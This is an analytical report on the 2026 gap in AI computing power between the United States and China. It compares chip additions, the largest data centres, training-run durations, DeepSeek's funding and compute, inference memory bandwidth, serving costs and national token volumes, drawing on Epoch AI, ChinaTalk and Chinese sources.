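Chinese state bodies say China is behind. The National Data Administration ranks it second in the world. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, a state research institute, says that China has less AI compute than the US and that the US leads by a wide margin in the size and growth of its computing clusters (刘 2026, *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*).

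Comparisons in gigawatts also overstate China's share of computing power, because its chips do less computation per unit of electricity. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* calculates from Epoch AI's ownership data that China has 11.5% of the world's AI compute measured by electrical power but about 5% measured in H100 equivalents.

### How much each country added in 2026

The conversion from dollars should be compared with this year's additions, not with the whole stock.

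The world is adding about 30 million H100e this year. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to account for 23 million. Google's TPUs added 2 million in the third quarter, twice as many as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The total is similar if calculated from the growth rate of the world's stock. If the 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 grow 2.6-fold in a year, the increase is 32 million.

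If the United States gets 72% of the new compute, as it has since 2022, it will add about 22 million H100e. Chinese designers will make about 1.1 million, or 5% of that. Smuggling at the rate ChinaTalk estimated for 2025 would add 312,000, and the few licensed H200s that reached the mainland would add perhaps another 50,000 to 100,000. China's total additions would be about 1.5 million, or 7% of the American figure.

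The official Chinese totals support this estimate. They rose by about 1,540 EFLOPS in the year to September 2026, equivalent to 1.55 million H100s. The totals are counted from Chinese facilities rather than chipmakers' sales, so they are the most independent check available. They don't show where the chips came from, and part of the increase may come from chips delivered earlier and only recently switched on.

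Chip counts therefore give a 2026 ratio of 5–7%, in the lower half of the 5–10% range estimated from spending. Part of the difference comes from the American side. Capex of $730 billion, with just over three-quarters going to AI, would buy 11 million H100e at New Carlisle's costs, or 16 million at the costs of a site filled with Nvidia's GB300. Both figures are well below the 22 million estimated from chip counts. Google's cheaper in-house chips could explain some of the shortfall. Oracle, SpaceX and the specialist cloud firms, which are not included in the $730 billion, could explain much of the rest.

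Neither calculation includes new overseas rentals. If Chinese firms had doubled their rented overseas capacity during 2026 from ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.03 million H100e, their total additions would have come to about 2.5 million, or 12% of the American total. That share is still below the 15–19% spending ratio, even though it includes capacity that others mostly paid for.

### Is the gap growing?

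The absolute gap is growing very quickly. The table below adds this year's estimated new chips to the stock at the end of 2025.

| | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.4 million H100e | 36 million H100e |
| Inside China | 1.9 million H100e | 3.4 million H100e |
| Difference | 12.5 million H100e | about 33 million H100e |
| Ratio | 13% | 9% |

To keep the ratio at 13%, China would have had to add 2.8 million H100e this year, nearly twice the estimated amount. With rented chips included, the ratio would still fall, from about 20% to 12% if Chinese firms rented as much as before, or to 15% if they had doubled their rentals. To hold it at 20%, they would have to rent 3.8 million H100e, almost four times ChinaTalk's median estimate, and the remote-access rule of November 2026 makes such an increase unlikely.

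Epoch AI found that the five US hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute was already rising in 2024 and 2025, while Chinese companies' share fell. In April 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the United States at about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China at 15%, which means China had about 20% as much as the United States. In the later import data, the figure is 14%. The two studies measure different things, so the drop only suggests that the gap widened.

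Official Chinese data suggest a much smaller decline. China's total grew 2.5-fold in the year to September 2026, nearly as fast as the 2.6-fold growth of the world's stock. One possible reason is that the official total counts working facilities, so its recent growth includes chips bought earlier. If so, China's growth will slow as the backlog clears. If instead the official growth rate fairly measures new supply, the ratio is close to flat.

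The spending ratio dipped in 2025 and then recovered to about its 2024 level, but the compute ratio did not recover. Chinese firms are spending more on chips that have become more expensive, while American firms are moving to faster ones. Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, will add to the difference. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not yet recorded any Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July, so these chips have barely begun to affect the figures.

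Chip imports could change the trend faster than Chinese manufacturers can. If Beijing had let in the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, China's additions for 2026 would have risen from 7% to about 10% of the American total. Larger sales looked possible early in the year. IFP, an American think tank, calculated that one possible volume of H200s would give Chinese labs about four times the computing power of all the chips China could make in 2026.

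Forecasts to 2030 differ on whether the gap will narrow or widen. Europe 2031 projects that China's share of world AI compute, measured in gigawatts, will rise from about 11% to 15% by 2031, with the US a little under 70%. Improvements in Huawei's chips may come late in that period. The company plans to get around its limited manufacturing technology by stacking circuits vertically, a method it calls LogicFolding, but the first Ascend chip to use it isn't due until 2030.

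The Chinese government is targeting 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). That implies slower growth, of about 37% a year from September's total. Europe 2031 projects that the world's AI capacity will grow by more than 50% a year in gigawatts, and compute will grow faster than that as chips become more efficient. If China only meets its target, its share of the world's AI compute will shrink. But China may well exceed the target, since its official total grew by 146% in the past year.

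## What does the gap mean for training?

National totals understate how much the compute gap matters for training, because a training run can use only the chips that one developer can bring together. In late 2026, the largest tracked AI data centre in China has about 8% of the computing power of the largest American one. DeepSeek reportedly had 20,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) in May, about 1% of what OpenAI had five months earlier. Yet DeepSeek's founder estimates that it is only 12 to 18 months behind the leading American labs.

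### Why the national total matters less

During training, thousands of chips each process part of the model or its data, then exchange their results before starting the next step. One slow or failed machine can hold up all the others. A developer can spread a run across several sites, but the links between sites are slower, and chips from different Chinese designers are hard to combine in one run.

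Huawei aimed to make 400,000 Ascend chips in 2025. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) calculated that about that many chips could in theory perform 10²⁸ operations a year, about 60 times as many as the large training run worked out below. They still doubted that the chips could produce a leading model, because dozens of developers share them, inference takes up much of the capacity, and large Huawei clusters had often used their chips inefficiently.

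American computing power isn't fully concentrated either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But the largest training runs have been growing four- to fivefold a year, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected in 2025 that, if trends continued, the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100e. That is close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million for all Chinese firms together, including what they rent abroad.

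### The largest sites

The American figures below are Epoch AI's from late November 2026. The Chinese figures date from July to November and come from Epoch AI's pages on each site, including *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* and *Alibaba Zhangbei*.

| Site | Chip owner | Computing power | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | 1,475,000 H100e | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 H100e | 824 MW |
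| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 H100e | 1,037 MW |
| VNET Bayin, Inner Mongolia | possibly ByteDance | 123,000 H100e | 221 MW |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 81,000 H100e | 170 MW |
| Zhangbei, Hebei | Alibaba | 32,000 H100e | 169 MW |

On 6 November, Epoch AI put Horinger at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, which is consistent with its August estimate of 1.1 million H100e for Colossus 2. The newer estimate of Colossus 2's capacity lowers Horinger's share to 5.5%.

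China's largest site is about two years behind the American record. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest AI data centre had 100,000 H100e in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025, and the record has doubled every seven months. The gap between top sites could narrow, since Epoch AI expects VNET Bayin to reach 388,000 H100e in the third quarter of 2027, about a fifth of the likely record by then. The expansion would need 265,000 H100e in new chips, equal to 30% of Huawei's output in 2026.

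The largest site that a Chinese developer uses may be in Malaysia. Epoch AI put DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Johor at about 280,000 H100e in April and projected 490,000 by October. ByteDance is presumably DayOne's main customer. If ByteDance uses most of Nusajaya, it has a site more than twice as powerful as any in the table's Chinese rows, but the US remote-access rule of November 2026 puts its access at risk.

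Estimates for individual Chinese sites can change a lot. Epoch AI's estimate for Zhangbei fell from about 130,000 H100e in June to 32,000 by mid-July, on the assumption that the site runs Nvidia's H20, which is slow at arithmetic. Horinger's working buildings are in two separate zones. If Huawei hasn't networked them together, a single training run there could use only part of the site's 81,000 H100e.

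Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives a cost of about $38 million per megawatt of IT power, the same as Epoch AI's figure for Horinger. Epoch AI therefore appears to apply the same cost per megawatt in both countries, so its estimates don't reveal Chinese prices.

### How long one training run would take

A standard rule of thumb puts the work in a training run at six operations for each active parameter and each token of training data. Active parameters are the ones that a model uses for any given token. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly believes that the largest models have about 800 billion of them. Suppose a developer trains such a model on 35 trillion tokens, roughly what the Chinese delivery company Meituan used for a recent model:

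> 6 × 800 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations

Chips don't sustain their peak speed during training. The table assumes 30% of peak 8-bit speed everywhere, which is Huawei's best-documented utilisation.

| Chips used | Computing power | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 H100e | 2 days |
| New Carlisle | 818,000 H100e | 4 days |
| VNET Bayin | 123,000 H100e | 27 days |
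| Horinger | 81,000 H100e | 40 days |
| Zhangbei | 32,000 H100e | 102 days |
| All of DeepSeek's chips, May 2026 | 20,000 H100e | 164 days |

Horinger would probably take much longer than 40 days. Most of its chips are Ascend 910Cs, which have no native support for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. At 16 bits the run would take about 81 days. Cunningham also assumes that a large Ascend cluster is productive only 40–75% of the time because of failures, restarts and communication delays, so the run would take 108 to 202 days. Colossus 2 would finish in under five days even if it were productive only half the time.

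Adding chips to a run brings diminishing returns, so a developer would instead use Colossus 2 to train a much larger model, or several models at once. In 90 days, at 30% utilisation, Colossus 2 could do the work of 40 such runs and Horinger the work of two.

So a developer could do a run of this size at one of China's largest sites, but would need the whole site for one to seven months. Reserving a site for that long is difficult when the same chips could be earning money from customers.

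### Computing power per developer

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers use, whether they own or rent it.

| Developer, December 2025 | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million H100e | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million H100e | 0.84–1.72 million |
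| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million H100e | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million H100e | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's figure is among the most reliable because the company disclosed its data-centre power, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted that to H100e using the likely mix of Nvidia chips, and got a similar result from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing.

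The explorer doesn't cover Chinese developers, so their totals are much rougher. ByteDance probably has the most. Epoch AI estimates that VNET Bayin and Nusajaya, where ByteDance may be the main user, together had about 400,000 H100e. Even if ByteDance had a third of the computing power ChinaTalk counts for Chinese firms, it would have about 930,000 H100e, just over half of OpenAI's total. It also needs many of those chips to recommend videos to its users. Meta has the same problem, and outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest that recommendation systems used about half of its computing power.

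Adding Zhangbei's 32,000 H100e to the 70,500 that Alibaba's chip unit had sold gives Alibaba a total of about 100,000. That total leaves out Alibaba's other Nvidia chips and its overseas rentals, but includes some chips that went to other companies. The true figure could be several times higher.

DeepSeek is far smaller. Liang reportedly told investors in May 2026 that it had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two.

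These comparisons set Chinese figures from 2026 against American ones from 2025, so they understate the gap. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI thought in May that it would probably quadruple again in 2026. That would give OpenAI about 7 million H100e by the end of 2026, two and a half times ChinaTalk's estimate for all Chinese firms.

### Training large models on Chinese chips

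Chinese companies can train large models without Nvidia chips. The best example is LongCat-2.0, which Meituan says it trained on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates about 48 billion per token. Cunningham estimates that training it took 10²⁵ operations, one-seventeenth as many as in the example above.

Meituan didn't name the chips, but it disclosed that they had less memory than an Nvidia H800, which has 80 gigabytes. That rules out Huawei's 910C and 950 series and points to the older 910B or something like it. Cunningham estimates that the final run would have taken about 33 days on 50,000 of those chips. The account is consistent, but it doesn't show how efficient the cluster was, because Meituan hasn't published the actual duration, utilisation or failure rate. LongCat's benchmark scores are close to those of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite,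 one of Google's lighter models.

Networking is one reason such runs are hard, since every extra chip needs connections. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system uses 6,912 optical modules, or 18 per accelerator, to link all its processors directly, according to Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes*. But Blablová and Rahman found in 2025 that Huawei's links had less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's. Meituan grouped its machines into units of up to 48 with fast internal connections, and says this raised training speed by about 30%.

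Reliability is harder to judge. Meituan says the run never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model, and describes systems that catch random memory errors. Huawei says it has cut daily training failures by 70% and raised utilisation 1.5-fold, but gives no baseline for either figure.

Software has probably improved most. In 2025, developers described Huawei's programming tools as unstable and poorly documented, and Huawei sent its own engineers to big customers to move their training code over. Liang now thinks AI can write much of the missing software, and he expects doubts about the Chinese chip ecosystem to disappear within a year. Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that DeepSeek's preferred programming language reduces performance by only 1–2%.

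Larger training runs on Chinese chips look possible. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, activates 104 billion parameters per token, and Cunningham estimates that training it took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete that training in about 49 days (range 33 to 146), while 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s would need about five. The 49-day figure matches a calculation that assumes 16-bit arithmetic and a quarter of the time lost. The 950DT also supports 8-bit arithmetic, and a developer who could use it throughout would need about 25 days. Part of the tenfold difference therefore seems to depend on the number format rather than the chips' reliability.

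How Chinese developers use their chips is better evidence than any of these estimates. TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia for inference and has no current plans to use them for training. According to a Reuters report that Cunningham cites, DeepSeek used Huawei chips for some of the training of its V4 model, but possibly only for the lighter stages after the main run. DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to keep their Nvidia chips for the most important runs.

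Huawei has announced a much larger training system, the Atlas 950 SuperCluster. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* (2025) gives its 8-bit speed as 524 exaFLOPS, or about 265,000 H100e. That is more than twice VNET Bayin and 18% of Colossus 2. But a full-size cluster needs more than 524,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips, in 64 units of 8,192 each. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 of these chips in 2026, so one cluster would use more than a year's production at that rate.

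### What DeepSeek's founder told investors

Liang made his remarks at a closed meeting in May 2026, and a transcript spread online in July. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed it. 虎嗅网, which published the text, warns that speech-recognition software produced it, that an AI tool edited it, and that its numbers may be wrong. But *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that an institution that invested in DeepSeek vouched for the transcript. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round days after the remarks went viral. The transcript is probably genuine, but individual figures in it could be wrong.

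Liang's most quoted line, in Stan's translation, is "We simply can't afford to train the largest models". He said this would be true even if DeepSeek spent all 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) of its new funding. He said matching the largest models would take 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Huawei 950s for training, not counting research.

Whether he is right depends on the price of chips. At Huawei's September asking price of 250,000 yuan, 200,000 chips would cost 50 billion yuan, which is all of the new money and leaves nothing for a building or electricity. At the $16,000 per chip estimated for DeepSeek's own order, they would cost 21 billion yuan. An American company could buy 50,000 GB300s for about 13 billion yuan at $40,000 a chip. A well-funded American start-up could therefore afford a training cluster that, built with Huawei chips, could take all of DeepSeek's new money.

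A cluster of 50,000 GB300s is also small by American standards. It amounts to 125,000 H100e, which is less than a tenth of Colossus 2 and about the size of VNET Bayin. ByteDance may already have that much computing power in one place.

Liang's figure of 800 billion active parameters for the largest American models is a guess, since their developers don't publish the number. He put the largest Chinese models at a few tens of billions, but Kimi K3 has more than that. If his guess is right, K3 still has only about an eighth as many active parameters as the largest American models.

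### Why Chinese models stay close

The strongest reason to doubt that compute decides the contest is that Chinese models perform well with less of it. Liang's estimates of DeepSeek's lag vary from six months to two years, even within one answer, while Zhang reports a range of 12 to 18 months. Some Western commentators call Kimi K3 a frontier-class model. Epoch AI wrote in May that open models like DeepSeek's were not too far behind in quality.

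If progress depended only on computing power, DeepSeek would be further behind. OpenAI already had about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, five times what DeepSeek had in May 2026, so the lag would be well over two years. Liang also said that DeepSeek gets its results with a twentieth of the American computing power. That ratio fits a comparison with OpenAI at the end of 2024, about 17 months before the meeting, when OpenAI had 386,000 H100e. DeepSeek had only about 1/87 of OpenAI's end-of-2025 total.

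Efficiency explains part of this. LongCat uses only about 3% of its parameters for each token, so its training took about a thirty-third of the operations that a model using all of them would need. But American developers can use the same methods, especially as DeepSeek publishes its models openly. Efficiency therefore helps a follower reach a given level with less computing power, but not overtake a rival that applies the same techniques to far more chips.

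Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output, could explain another part. It lets a developer copy skills without repeating all the work that first produced them. The stronger model has to exist first, so distillation can shorten a lag but is a poor way to end one. Benchmark scores can't separate its effect from that of better engineering, and a distilled model may do better on familiar tests than on new kinds of work.

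But developers also need computing power for experiments. DeepSeek's often-quoted figure of $5.576 million for an earlier model covered only the final run, as Allen told a US House committee in written testimony. It left out hundreds of earlier experiments. Cunningham thinks the final run may use a fifth or less of all the computing power that goes into a model. If so, a Chinese developer with just enough computing power for a large final run doesn't have enough for the research behind it. OpenAI devoted about half of its computing power to research and training in 2025. Half of its year-end total is about 870,000 H100e, more than 40 times what DeepSeek had for research, training and customers combined.

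Liang blames much of the supposed talent gap on the shortage of chips, because researchers with fewer chips can try fewer ideas. But he also said that research on chain of thought, in which a model reasons step by step before answering, needed few chips and mainly took ideas, according to 凤凰网科技. Small budgets therefore hurt most when an idea works only at large scale or can only be tested there. Liang says DeepSeek has never come close to the point where a larger model stops helping.

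DeepSeek's fundraising suggests that efficiency is no longer enough. The company relied entirely on Liang's money until spring 2026. The Information reported that it then raised outside money because it was alarmed by Anthropic's release of Mythos, a much stronger model.

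## What does the gap mean for inference?

The gap is narrower for inference than for training because generating text depends less on arithmetic and more on memory bandwidth. At the end of 2025, chips in China had about 13% as much peak computing power as those in the United States, but roughly 25% as much memory bandwidth. Chinese services also handle as much traffic as American ones. ByteDance's models processed more than 180 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, while Google's processed about 105 trillion a day in May. But the computation needed per token varies so much that these totals are a poor guide to computing power.

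### Why generating text depends on memory

To generate each token, a chip reads the model's active parameters from memory and performs about two operations with each one, a multiplication and an addition. A parameter stored at 8 bits is one byte, so serving a single user takes about two operations per byte read. An H100 can do about 590 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time, and faster ones wouldn't speed up generation.

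A chip performs more operations per byte if it serves many users each time it reads the model's weights from memory. With 100 users, it performs about 200 operations per byte. An H100 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 300 users. The H20, Nvidia's chip for China, reaches its limit at about 37 because it has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but 19% more memory bandwidth.

The table shows the most that each chip could produce with a 70-billion-parameter model stored at 8 bits, calculated from the chips' specifications.

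| Users served together | H100, tokens per second | H20, tokens per second | H20 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 57 | 119% |
| 16 | 770 | 910 | 119% |
| 44 | 2,100 | 2,100 | 100% |
| 100 | 4,800 | 2,100 | 44% |
| 300 | 14,100 | 2,100 | 15% |

These figures don't include the data a chip must read for each user's conversation. A model stores intermediate results for each earlier token in a conversation and normally reads them back to write the next token. A chip can read the model's parameters once for many users, but it has to read each user's stored results separately. With long conversations, memory can therefore remain the limit even when a chip serves many users, which helps the H20.

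In training and in reading a long prompt, by contrast, the chip processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters. Its speed then depends mainly on computing power, so an H20 does only about 15% as much work as an H100 in the same time.

Ranking chips by arithmetic speed can therefore mislead. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* rates a newer Nvidia chip, the B30A, as more than 12 times as powerful as the H20. But to generate text 12 times as fast as the H20 for a few users, the B30A would have to read 48 terabytes a second from memory, more than twice the bandwidth of Nvidia's next flagship, Rubin.

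### The gap measured in memory bandwidth

The national chip counts can be converted to bandwidth. ChinaTalk counts about 1.5 million H20s, which each read 4 terabytes a second, and 650,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, which each read 3.2. For most other chips, 3.3 terabytes a second per H100e is a reasonable assumption, since the H100 and the B300 are both close to that figure.

| China as a share of the US | Peak arithmetic | Memory bandwidth |
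|---|---|---|
| Stock, end of 2025 | 13% | about 25% |
| Added in 2026 | 7% | about 8% |
| Stock, end of 2026 | 9% | about 15% |

H20s account for half of Chinese bandwidth at the end of 2025 but only 12% of the arithmetic. Chinese firms bought them before April 2025, and the chips that have replaced them have less bandwidth relative to their arithmetic. Huawei's expected output for 2026 equals about 350,000 B300s in arithmetic and 480,000 in bandwidth. The bandwidth figure isn't higher because half of the chips are 950PRs, which have slow memory. China's advantage in bandwidth is therefore shrinking as H20s become a smaller part of its stock.

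Even 25% is probably too high for agentic work. A GB300 has 2.4 times the bandwidth of an H100 but scores about 25 times as high on Epoch AI's inference index, partly because 72 linked GB300s can run one model together. H20s in ordinary eight-chip servers can't do that, so they would count for much less on this index than they do by bandwidth.

### What it costs to serve a model

Cunningham modelled 16,000 Ascend chips running V4 Pro, DeepSeek's larger model. In theory, they could process 6.9 trillion tokens a day, counting both prompts and generated text. The chips would fill about 42 CloudMatrix 384 systems, so each system would process 164 billion tokens a day. Cunningham compares this with the InferenceX benchmark, in which an Nvidia GB300 rack processed about 79 billion tokens a day.

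The costs below cover hardware, the building, electricity and staff, spread over three years, at the same prices as in the 400-megawatt example. The rack's 72 chips cost $40,000 each, not counting other parts, and the CloudMatrix system costs $8 million.

| | GB300 rack | CloudMatrix, theoretical | CloudMatrix, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 0.9 million | 1.9 million | 0.9–1.3 million |
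| Cost over three years | $6.2 million | $13.3 million | $13.3 million |
| Cost per million tokens | $0.07 | $0.07 | $0.11–0.16 |

The realistic column uses Cunningham's allowance for downtime and uneven demand, which cuts the fleet's output to 3.1–4.8 trillion tokens a day. A token then costs 1.5 to 2.3 times as much on Huawei's system as on Nvidia's. But the Nvidia figure comes from a benchmark and includes no such allowance. If everyday use lowered the Nvidia rack's output by the same proportion, the two systems would cost about the same per token.

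Cunningham notes that the benchmark also favoured Nvidia, because it used shorter prompts and software written for Nvidia's chips. A measured CloudMatrix result on the same test would be much better evidence than this comparison. The theoretical figures are at least consistent with memory bandwidth limiting output, since CloudMatrix has 2.1 times the rack's bandwidth and 2.1 times its output.

Chinese hardware therefore doesn't explain why Chinese AI services are so cheap. ByteDance charges 6 yuan ($0.90) per million input tokens and 30 yuan ($4.50) per million output tokens for Doubao 2.1 Pro, its leading model in June 2026. The company says the model costs almost 80% less to use than Anthropic's frontier models, according to 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026). Since Chinese hardware costs at least as much per token as US hardware, a discount that large has to come mostly from models that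 need less computation per token, or from lower margins.

### How many tokens each side processes

ByteDance reports more tokens than Google, but their totals may not cover the same things. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) gives a total of 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across all the company's "surfaces", meaning its own products and its services for developers. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) gives a later figure of nearly 32 billion tokens a minute for the developer services alone.

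| Count | Date | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, all use of Doubao models | June 2026 | over 180 trillion |
| Google, all products and services | May 2026 | about 105 trillion |
| Google, developer services only | October 2026 | about 46 trillion |
| DeepSeek, paid services (estimate) | mid-2026 | 3–10 trillion |
| Chinese public clouds combined | average for 2025 | 5.3 trillion |

The last row shows that token totals depend heavily on which tokens are counted. ByteDance had 49.5% of that cloud market, or 2.6 trillion tokens a day. Yet its models were already processing 12.7 trillion a day in March 2025 and more than 30 trillion in September, according to KrASIA's *Doubao usage surges past 30 trillion tokens* (2025). Cloud customers therefore probably accounted for less than a fifth of the total, and ByteDance's own apps for most of the rest. At Google, developer services accounted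 for about a quarter of all tokens in May 2026.

The cloud figures give only a rough upper limit for Alibaba and Baidu. The two companies and every other Chinese provider except ByteDance together accounted for about 2.7 trillion tokens a day in 2025, excluding use in the providers' own apps. *百度Q3财报* (罗, 2026) reports that Baidu's revenue from outside customers' tokens was more than 12 times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier.

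Large customers offer a fairer comparison between providers. More than 375 Google Cloud customers each used over a trillion tokens in the year to May 2026. In June, ByteDance had more than 200 customers using a trillion a year, twice as many as at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 200 in 2025, along with some 9,000 that used more than 10 billion tokens, according to ChinaTalk. Together, those OpenAI customers used at least 0.8 trillion tokens a day, but they are only one part of its business. For Microsoft, ChinaTalk cites 15 million paid seats, which can't be converted into tokens without knowing how many tokens each user consumes.

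The scope of China's national count of daily AI token use has probably changed. The count stood at 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, when Doubao alone had passed 120 trillion, according to CGTN (2026). By June it exceeded 500 trillion, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). Doubao accounted for only about 60 trillion of the increase. If the scope had stayed the same, combined usage of all other Chinese models would have grown from about 20 trillion to 320 trillion tokens a day in three months.

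Estimates of how many chips a given number of tokens requires vary just as widely. ChinaTalk assumes that one H100e processes about 0.8 million tokens an hour. At that rate, 500 trillion tokens a day would require 26 million H100e, about nine times ChinaTalk's estimate for all Chinese firms. At the GB300 rack's benchmark rate, the same traffic would require only 1.1 million. The actual number depends on the size of the models and on how many of the tokens the system has already processed.

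### How sparse models and agents change the capacity needed

Using smaller models is the most effective way to process more tokens with a fixed supply of chips. In Cunningham's model, 16,000 Ascends could process 6.9 trillion tokens a day with V4 Pro and 24 trillion with the smaller V4 Flash, or 11–17 trillion with Flash in realistic conditions. V4 Flash already handles an estimated 70% of DeepSeek's agentic traffic. A fleet of that size could therefore meet most or all of DeepSeek's estimated paid demand of 3–10 trillion tokens a day, which excludes its free chatbot.

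Sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, need less arithmetic but not necessarily less memory. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them in 896 groups called experts, and sends each token to 16 of those. A single token therefore uses only a small part of the model, but different tokens use different experts. If experts were chosen evenly and at random, 256 tokens processed together would use 99% of them, and the chips would have to read almost the whole model.

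Each expert would then work on only four or five of those 256 tokens, so the chips would do about nine operations for every byte of expert parameters. With a model without experts, they would do 512 per byte. To give each expert 300 tokens, the system would have to process about 17,000 at once, which takes many closely linked chips. CloudMatrix is well suited to this because it links 384 chips.

Sparsity therefore reduces Chinese firms' disadvantage in arithmetic but increases their disadvantage in memory, which is already their main bottleneck. Stored at 8 bits each, K3's parameters fill the memory of about 10 B300s, or 29 of the 96-gigabyte Huawei 950DTs expected this year.

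Agents raise demand because they repeatedly search for information, reread their context, call tools and process the results, so a task can use far more tokens than a question to a chatbot. However, many of those tokens take little computing power because the service can cache its earlier work on a document instead of processing the document again.

ByteDance's prices show how common caching is. Cached input tokens for Doubao 2.1 Pro cost 1.2 yuan per million, a fifth of the normal input price. *Token调用量增长超10倍！豆包大模型2.1上线，Seedance 2.5预计7月初正式上线* reports an average price of 1.96 yuan ($0.29) per million tokens for coding and agent work. At list prices, the average can be that low only if 84% to 97% of the tokens come from the cache. Much of the growth in token volumes may therefore need little extra arithmetic, although the cache takes up memory or storage.

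### Signs of shortage

Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in May 2026 that "almost no card in Alibaba's servers is idle", according to GMT Eight's *Tencent and Alibaba Accelerate AI Spending* (2026). In November 2025, he had warned that even the fastest possible deployment of servers couldn't meet demand. His May statement suggests that Alibaba had few spare cards to sell. It can be true even if ChinaTalk is right that deployed inference chips are busy only 55% of the time, because a card assigned to a customer may not be working all the time.

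Price rises are weaker evidence of a capacity shortage. Alibaba, Baidu and the AI developer Z.ai were raising prices for models and cloud services by April 2026, but *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze, and a new word* (Gordon, 2026) links this to pressure to make money from AI. Z.ai's parent company lost 4.7 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of 724 million yuan. ByteDance, meanwhile, was advertising prices far below Anthropic's, and a company with no capacity left would gain little from attracting more customers.

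Growth in ByteDance's token use may already be slowing. According to the company's own milestones, daily use quadrupled in the six months to March 2026, an average of doubling every three months, but rose by only half in the three months after that. Tan Dai, who runs ByteDance's cloud business, said in June that token use showed no sign of a slowdown. A shortage of chips could explain the slower growth, but so could the difficulty of keeping up such a fast rate.

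Everlyn and colleagues report both high vacancy in Chinese data centres and a shortage of AI capacity. The two can coexist because an empty hall can't serve models without accelerators.

American firms show similar signs of scarcity. From 9 October 2026, Google limited free Gemini accounts to Flash-Lite, its lightest model, without giving a reason. Four days later, it released the stronger Gemini 4 Argon to paying consumers only. This could be rationing or a way to sell subscriptions. Rental prices for Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips more than doubled between January and October, which is clearer evidence of scarcity.

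Neither country's shortage has stopped its services from growing. Google's developer services processed 40% more tokens in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and more than four times as many as a year earlier. Doubao's volume grew more than tenfold in the year to June. The main difference in how companies can respond is that Google can add large numbers of its own chips, while Chinese firms depend more on making each chip process more tokens.

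### Selling AI services abroad

The gap limits Chinese sales abroad less than it limits training. At the rates Cunningham considers realistic for V4 Pro, matching the October volume of Google's developer services would take 150,000 to 240,000 Ascend chips. DeepSeek's planned order of 160,000 Ascend 950DTs falls within that range. This compares only volume, and customers who want the strongest model may not accept V4 Pro. Chinese firms would also have to take those chips from customers at home.

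Some Chinese AI companies already sell mainly to customers abroad. MiniMax earned 70% of its $79 million revenue overseas in 2025. By April 2026, Chinese models had overtaken American ones on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many companies' models. DeepSeek's three leading models receive about 1.1 trillion tokens a day through it. But OpenRouter is a small part of the market, and its rankings may mostly reflect price because its customers can switch easily.

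Open models let Chinese developers reach foreign users without supplying any computing power. For example, the American coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and Alibaba's Qwen models have users from Southeast Asia to the Middle East. The developer gives up most of the revenue, because whoever runs the model can charge for it. Alibaba and Z.ai have recently released some models as closed models, at least at first. If that becomes the norm, they will earn more from each foreign user but will have to find the chips to serve those users.

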